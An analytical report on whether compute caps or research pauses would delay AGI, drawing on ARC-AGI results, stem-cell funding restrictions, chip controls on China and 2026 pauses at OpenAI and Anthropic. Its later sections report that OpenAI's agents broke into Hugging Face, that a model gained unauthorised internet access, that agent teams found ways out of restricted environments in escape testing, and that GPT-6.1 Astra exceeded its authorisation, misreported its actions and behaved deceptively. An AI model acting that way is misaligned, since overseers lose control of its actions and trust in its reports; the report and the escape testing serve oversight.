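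Both groups are self-selected. Academics have less access to frontier models and good reasons to hope that progress needs ideas more than money, while many people went into AI safety because they found language models alarming. The survey question was about scaling up current approaches, so someone could answer "unlikely" and still expect a modified language model to become AGI in a few years. Respondents also answered before the improvements of 2025 and 2026.

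Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks are one place to look for those improvements. He designed them to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't met before. In the early versions, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new grid. In 2024 Chollet said that existing methods had plateaued, and he doubted that scaling up language models would solve the test.

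ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, came out in March 2025, when the best AI systems scored only a few percent. In February 2026, Google reported 84.6% for its Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI-3, released the next month, replaced the grids with small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, gives these verified results for AI:

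| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with memory features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

The same model produced both September scores on the same day. The scores differ because of the surrounding software, which manages what stays in the model's context during a long game. A cap on training runs would not prevent that kind of improvement.

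These results are strong evidence against Chollet's forecast of a plateau. He could fairly reply that the later models aren't the ones he criticised, because reinforcement learning has since taken leading models well beyond predicting text. He had also always accepted that language models might succeed as part of a larger system. But the people who made these changes were working on language models at companies that had bet on them, so it is hard to argue that the whole effort was a detour. A cap that covered these models would have slowed work on the abilities Chollet thought language models lacked.

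The scores don't show that language models can become AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and a company can train its models on similar games once it knows what the test looks like. In his June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau" and compared language models to chess engines. Stockfish 18 easily beats Stockfish 17, which easily beats Stockfish 16, but no chess engine is about to take over the world. He thinks language models might likewise keep improving at some things forever but remain bad at others that matter more.

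A rising score on any one test is compatible with Byrnes's view. Only an improvement at something he says language models will never do would count against it. His clearest example is founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, which no AI system has done. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, he said that language models struggle more the further they get from anything in their training data. He thinks they get most of their power from imitating people, whereas the brain relies on reinforcement learning and planning.

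He also conceded in the interview that, if forced to guess earlier, he would have underestimated what language models can now do. This matters because language models have improved at programming, science questions and unfamiliar games within the same few years, whereas a chess engine improves only at chess. The cryptography-related algorithm that Claude models helped develop is also some evidence that language models aren't firmly limited to existing knowledge, though people took part in that work. None of this refutes Byrnes's position, but the list of things that language models supposedly can't do has become shorter. Someone who in 2024 gave them an even chance of reaching AGI should probably give them a better chance now.

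### Two paths under one cap

Suppose language models would lead to AGI in 5 years and a different paradigm would in 15. A cap makes the first path take three times as long, or 15 years. Some blocked researchers switch to the other paradigm and cut its time by a fifth, to 12 years. AGI then arrives by the other path after 12 years, a delay of seven years and a slowdown factor of 2.4. Someone who looked only at language models would have expected a ten-year delay and a factor of 3.

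Now suppose language models can never become AGI. Without a cap, AGI arrives after 15 years by the other path. The same cap shortens this to 12 years, a slowdown factor of 0.8.

Whether a cap delays AGI on average therefore depends on the chance that language models can get there, *p*, and on how much switching shortens the other path. If switching cuts that path by a fraction *r*, the cap changes the average date by

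*p* × (15(1 − *r*) − 5) − (1 − *p*) × 15*r* = 10*p* − 15*r* years

With a cut of a fifth, the cap delays AGI on average when *p* is above 30%. Someone who gives language models a 10% chance, which may be close to Byrnes's view, should expect the cap to bring AGI forward by two years on average. At 80%, the average delay is five years. The table shows how much these results depend on switching, and includes a case in which the cap slows the other path because researchers there lose funding or better AI assistants.

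| Effect of the cap on the other path | AGI if language models can reach it (5 years without a cap) | AGI if they can't (15 years without a cap) | The cap delays AGI on average if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth longer | 15 years | 18 years | Anything |
| No change | 15 years | 15 years | Above 0% |
| A tenth shorter | 13.5 years | 13.5 years | Above 15% |
| A fifth shorter | 12 years | 12 years | Above 30% |
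| Half as long | 7.5 years | 7.5 years | Above 75% |

Under the staffing assumption above, halving the time the other path takes would require 18 times as many researchers, so the last row looks unlikely. If researchers switching to that path shorten it by a fifth at most, the cap makes sense as a way to gain time as long as language models have at least about a one in three chance of reaching AGI.

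The average also doesn't show that a cap could rule out the earlier date, which matters to people who most fear an early AGI. Without a cap, AGI in this example comes after either 5 years or 15, and nobody knows which. With a cap and a cut of a fifth, it comes after 12 years in both cases. A government that thought 5 years far too short to prepare might accept the cap even at a *p* of 20%, although AGI would then come a year earlier on average.

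These figures assume that the other paradigm needs little compute, as Byrnes expects. If it needs as much as Alexander describes, the cap slows it too. Suppose 12 of its 15 years go into finding the method and three into training it at a large scale. Switching cuts the search by a fifth, to 9.6 years, and the cap triples the training time to nine. The path then takes 18.6 years instead of 15, so the cap delays AGI even if language models are never enough to reach it.

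In category C, AGI may need both a strong language model and a new idea, so it arrives only when both are ready. Suppose the language model would take 5 years and the idea 15. A cap that delays the model to 15 years and shortens the wait for the idea to 12 would still leave AGI 15 years away. But if the idea would have taken only 9 years, which is Alexander's median for an advance as large as the transformer, the cap would delay AGI by six years, from 9 to 15. That fits Byrnes's view that a pause is "maybe good" in this category.

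Restrictions would delay products in all these cases, because customers now buy language models, whatever AGI turns out to be. A stronger model that would have been ready in two years would take six. If language models can't become AGI and Byrnes is right about their successor, AGI would still arrive three years early despite that four-year delay.

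## What happened when research was restricted

Nobody has measured how AI researchers respond to a long restriction, but such measurements exist for stem-cell research. In 2001 the US government limited its funding of research on human embryonic stem cells, and several groups later counted what scientists published and what companies developed. The evidence is much weaker on the effects of two recent AI cases, the American controls on chip sales to China and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

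### American stem-cell research after 2001

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998. Extracting them destroys the embryo, and in August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research would be limited to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. If they also had federal grants for work on the approved lines, they had to keep two separate laboratories.

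Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research Americans would have published without the policy. They took 16 important papers on these cells from a government report of June 2001, counted the papers that cited them each year, and sorted those by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States. Other countries were investing more in science at the time, so the American share might have fallen anyway. To allow for this, they made the same count for about 50 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field had also taken off in the United States in 1998 and seemed about as exciting, but the policy didn't affect it, and researchers couldn't easily move from one field to the other. Their estimate of the policy's effect is how much more American output fell, relative to foreign output, in stem cells than in RNA interference.

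| Years | American research building on the 16 papers |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% below the expected level |
| 2002–2003 | 59% below |
| 2004–2007 | 29% below |

By 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. If the expected output was the same every year, American scientists did about 4.2 years' worth of this research in seven years, a slowdown factor of 1.7. Worldwide output may have fallen much less. Furman and colleagues found no statistically significant change in it relative to research on RNA interference, although 16 papers are too few to rule out a moderate change.

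Bush's announcement can't be the main cause of the 2001 figure. A project takes six months to a year to reach print, so scientists had begun most of that year's papers before August. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze grant applications in the field, but they acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the uncertainty from that of the policy. The later recovery also depends partly on which field is used for comparison. When they compared American work with other stem-cell research instead of RNA interference, it fell behind only in 2002 and 2003. That comparison is less reliable, though, because scientists could move between the two stem-cell fields.

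### How the scientists recovered

The universities that could find other funding recovered fastest. Output at the 25 highest-ranked American universities averaged 33% below the expected level and had almost fully recovered after 2003, while output at other American institutions averaged 46% below and recovered only in part. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004, which had received about $50 million from donors by 2006.

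Other American researchers worked with foreign colleagues. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers by Americans alone fell much further. Several states also offered money, including California, whose voters approved $3 billion in 2004. State money can't explain the start of the recovery, because the first state to pay out research grants, New Jersey, did so only in December 2005.

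The policy restricted only one step of the research, creating new cell lines, which is called derivation. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, sorted 993 papers by subject to see whether that step suffered most. The American share of derivation papers fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005. Over the same period, the American share of papers on turning the cells into other types rose from 25% to 32%, and its share of papers on medical applications rose from 25% to 33%. China, Britain and South Korea all increased their shares of derivation papers.

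Work on new starting material slowed while work with the old material grew, which is roughly what people expect from a restriction on frontier AI that leaves existing models in use. But the numbers are small. The shares of 25% and 14% could represent as few as 2 out of 8 and 5 out of 36. The American share of derivation papers must also have recovered after 2005, since it averaged 24% over the whole of 1998 to 2008.

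In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They found that Americans contributed to 34% of the 1,847 human embryonic stem-cell papers published from 1999 to 2010, the same as their share in RNA interference and more than their 29% share in other stem-cell research.

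This conflicts with Furman and colleagues less than it seems to. Only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so the worst years barely affect an average over the decade. Vakili and colleagues also found an early lag, which lasted until about 2005. They counted every paper on the subject, while Furman and colleagues counted only papers that built on the 16 early ones. An American who started a completely new line of work would therefore appear in Vakili's count but perhaps not in Furman's. Together, the two studies most plausibly show a large loss for about three years, followed by a recovery, so that the loss barely shows in the decade's total.

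### Countries with stricter rules

Ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, had stricter rules than the United States. Vakili and colleagues describe them as "constrained", which usually meant that they banned work on human embryonic stem cells but allowed other stem-cell research. These countries produced 28% of the papers on other stem cells but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. If the shares would otherwise have been equal, the restrictions reduced these countries' embryonic stem-cell research by about 60%. They lagged throughout the decade.

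Bans therefore seem to have had a much larger and longer effect than the loss of federal money. The comparison is cruder than the American one, because it has no "before" period, and Vakili and colleagues put some countries in this group for their cultural attitudes rather than their laws. The research also continued elsewhere. Countries with permissive rules took part in 54% of the embryonic papers, compared with 43% of other stem-cell papers. American scientists were 3.9 times as likely to work with partners in permissive countries as with partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the comparison fields.

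The constrained countries are the better guide to how a national ban would affect AI research, and the United States is the better guide to how a loss of public funding would affect it. Neither case shows what would happen if every major country adopted the same rule.

### From the laboratory to new treatments

The effects seem to have reached companies later than universities. Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, tracked cell therapies as they entered clinical or pre-clinical trials. American companies started 26 projects in 2002, and foreign companies started 5. In 2005, American companies started 10 and foreign companies 24, but American companies led again in 2006. American universities' share of commercial deals in cell therapy fell from 16% in 1998–2000 to 10% in 2001–2003, then returned to 16%.

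The timing is consistent with a restriction that affects basic research first and products later. American publications reached their lowest point relative to foreign ones in 2003, and company projects reached theirs about two years later. But the fall from 26 to 10 looks too large for the funding policy alone to explain. Cell therapy includes far more than embryonic cells, and more than a third of the American projects used patients' own cells, which the policy did not cover. Huang and Jong think the effects spread because managers and investors lost confidence in the whole field. They may be right, but annual counts this small also vary by chance.

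They also found that American projects started from 2001 to 2003 failed more often than foreign ones, at 92% compared with 85%. Only 27 of these projects were foreign, and two more failures among them would have closed the gap. The difference is clearly statistically significant only with the fullest set of controls. The later journal version, *Public Funding for Science and the Value of Corporate R&D Projects* (Huang and Jong, 2019), concludes more generally that uncertainty about public science affects which projects companies start and stop.

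### Where AI differs from stem cells

Stem-cell research was cheap enough for donors to rescue. The federal government spent about $24 million on embryonic stem-cell research in 2005, and American states provided $250 million in 2007. Harvard's stem-cell institute had raised $50 million by 2006, which would pay for about eleven hours of Anthropic's computing at its recent rate of spending. No university or charity could take over frontier training if the AI companies had to stop.

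The search for a new learning paradigm might be cheap enough to continue with other funding. If Byrnes is right that AGI needs a new idea and few chips, limiting funding for that search in one country would probably have much the same effect as it did for stem cell research. The best-connected groups would find other money within a few years, and some of the rest would work with people abroad.

Furman and colleagues expect scientists to get around a restriction most often when the field is exciting, other funding is available, and the scientists disagree with the reason for the rule. AI clearly meets the first condition. The third is less certain, since 1,386 employees of frontier companies have asked for the means to slow automated AI research. Stem-cell researchers mostly wanted to carry on, so a restriction on AI might get more cooperation than the stem-cell restrictions did, at least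 in companies where many employees signed the request.

### Chip controls on China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a version of its H100 that exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The US government banned the H800 too in October 2023, and has since both tightened and loosened the rules. The controls limit how many good chips a Chinese company can get, but not what it does with them.

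DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months. To save computing power, it designed V3 to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster. It also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips.

The last of these is the easiest to credit to the controls, since it made up for the slow connections that Nvidia had introduced to comply with them. The other methods would save money for any laboratory. Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 had cost about as much as one would expect from the existing trend in efficiency. If he is right, there is no extra gain to attribute to scarcity. He supports strict controls and competes with DeepSeek, so he isn't neutral, but his point is reasonable because American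 laboratories with far more chips were also getting more efficient.

There is also no comparison case here, as there was with RNA interference. A fair test would compare China with an otherwise identical country whose researchers had all the chips they wanted. China was also never fully cut off from chips. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls began. Smugglers brought in more, and Chinese companies could rent chips in foreign data centres.

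Chinese developers could also save on experiments by learning from others. V3 was trained to predict several words at once, a method that Meta had published earlier in 2024. Distillation is another shortcut, and Anthropic's complaint about MiniMax suggests that some companies have used it on a large scale. A model built with this kind of help can look more efficient to develop than it was, because others did and paid for part of the work.

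Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. DeepSeek released R1, its first major reasoning model, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Without the controls, the gap might have been much smaller or about the same.

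The chip shortage has affected products. In February 2025 DeepSeek temporarily stopped letting developers buy more credit for its models because it didn't have enough servers. But the shortage may have affected research more. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took most of his team's computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote a huge amount to the next generation. If other Chinese companies made the same choice, the controls slowed research toward AGI more than deployment. Anthropic was also short of chips but put research first. So whether a shortage slows research or products more depends on whether the company thinks it can risk disappointing its customers.

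The Chinese case probably understates the effect of a worldwide limit on computing power. Chinese companies could read the papers and query the models of unrestricted rivals. If every laboratory were short of chips, there would be no leader to copy. But Barnett found that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of past innovations, which suggests that developers would keep finding new methods on their own.

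### OpenAI's four interruptions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, its next flagship model, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Over the next two months it interrupted its work in several ways, and news reports often describe these interruptions together as a pause.

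| What OpenAI stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | For two weeks, announced on 18 August | Resumed |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Started again on 28 August |
| Training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models | From 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October |
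| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Confirmed on 28 September | No new date given |

The first halt gave OpenAI time to strengthen its research environments and test their defences. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company continued smaller training runs to check how the models behaved while the largest one was on hold. OpenAI restarted the large run at the end of August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A significant number of other jobs were still on hold in mid-August, until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety research first. The company said the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, but gave no figures.

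The September halt was the broadest because it also covered OpenAI's own use of its best models. A research model had gained limited internet access through a configuration error. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and the agents found several ways out that the company hadn't known about. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training. The halt lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

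Customers would hardly have noticed the halt in OpenAI's work on stronger models, because they could still use finished models and even received new ones. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed in the week before 29 September, during the halt.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

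OpenAI meant GPT-6.1 Astra to run in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, and to handle harder tasks with less human help. In internal tests, the model went beyond what it was authorised to do and didn't always report its actions accurately. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* ("OpenAI abandons GPT-6.1 Astra before launch") cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved deceptively more often than the previous version. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the company had an extremely high standard for safety and alignment in models it ships to users.

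OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training, so the cancellation meant that customers lost a product while the company kept most of what it had learned and built. It may have delayed research a little, since a model that misreports its own work is a poor research assistant, and fixing the problem takes staff and chips. But the company's own researchers may be able to use the model under close monitoring. Of the four interruptions, this is the clearest case of a restriction on products that had little effect on the core path to AGI.

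### Anthropic's halts and the capability trend

Anthropic also stopped some of its riskier work in the summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Halting outside evaluations doesn't slow training, although it could delay a release that depends on the results. Pausing environments slows training, but only on the tasks they teach.

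The company continued its other training. It released Opus 5.5 in September, and three unreleased models finished training between July and October. It later postponed pretraining, which affects the core path to AGI more directly, but in December the postponement was still too recent to show up in any measurement.

The summer pauses did not visibly slow progress either. In its assessment of Anthropic, which covers the period up to October, METR found that capabilities were rising nearly twice as fast as a year earlier. At OpenAI, experiments per researcher reached a record in August, the month the company announced the two-week halt.

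OpenAI's two halts with known lengths add up to 25 days, and even a complete stop of that length would be hard to detect. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, and each 2.7-fold gain adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, then the frontier rises by about 15 points a year, or one point in 25 days, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so nobody could tell a 25-day delay from ordinary variation. Chips also kept arriving during the halts. In Gan's model of temporary pauses, stopping all research for the first 25 days of an 18-month project delays the end by only about nine days.

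OpenAI's monitoring can require 20% extra compute, which may delay the company's research more than the halts did. If that applied to all of its research compute, OpenAI could do about 17% less computing for research with the same chips. With the AI Futures Project's elasticity of 0.4, research would go 7% slower, a delay of about 26 days over a year. The actual slowdown is smaller because the monitoring doesn't cover everything, but it continues for as long as the rule does.

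These pauses are weak evidence of what a long restriction would do. Investors knew the pauses would end, and nobody had time to change jobs or move abroad. American stem-cell scientists took about three years to find new money and partners, so an 11-day halt can't show where AI researchers would go if the law kept them from their work for three years.
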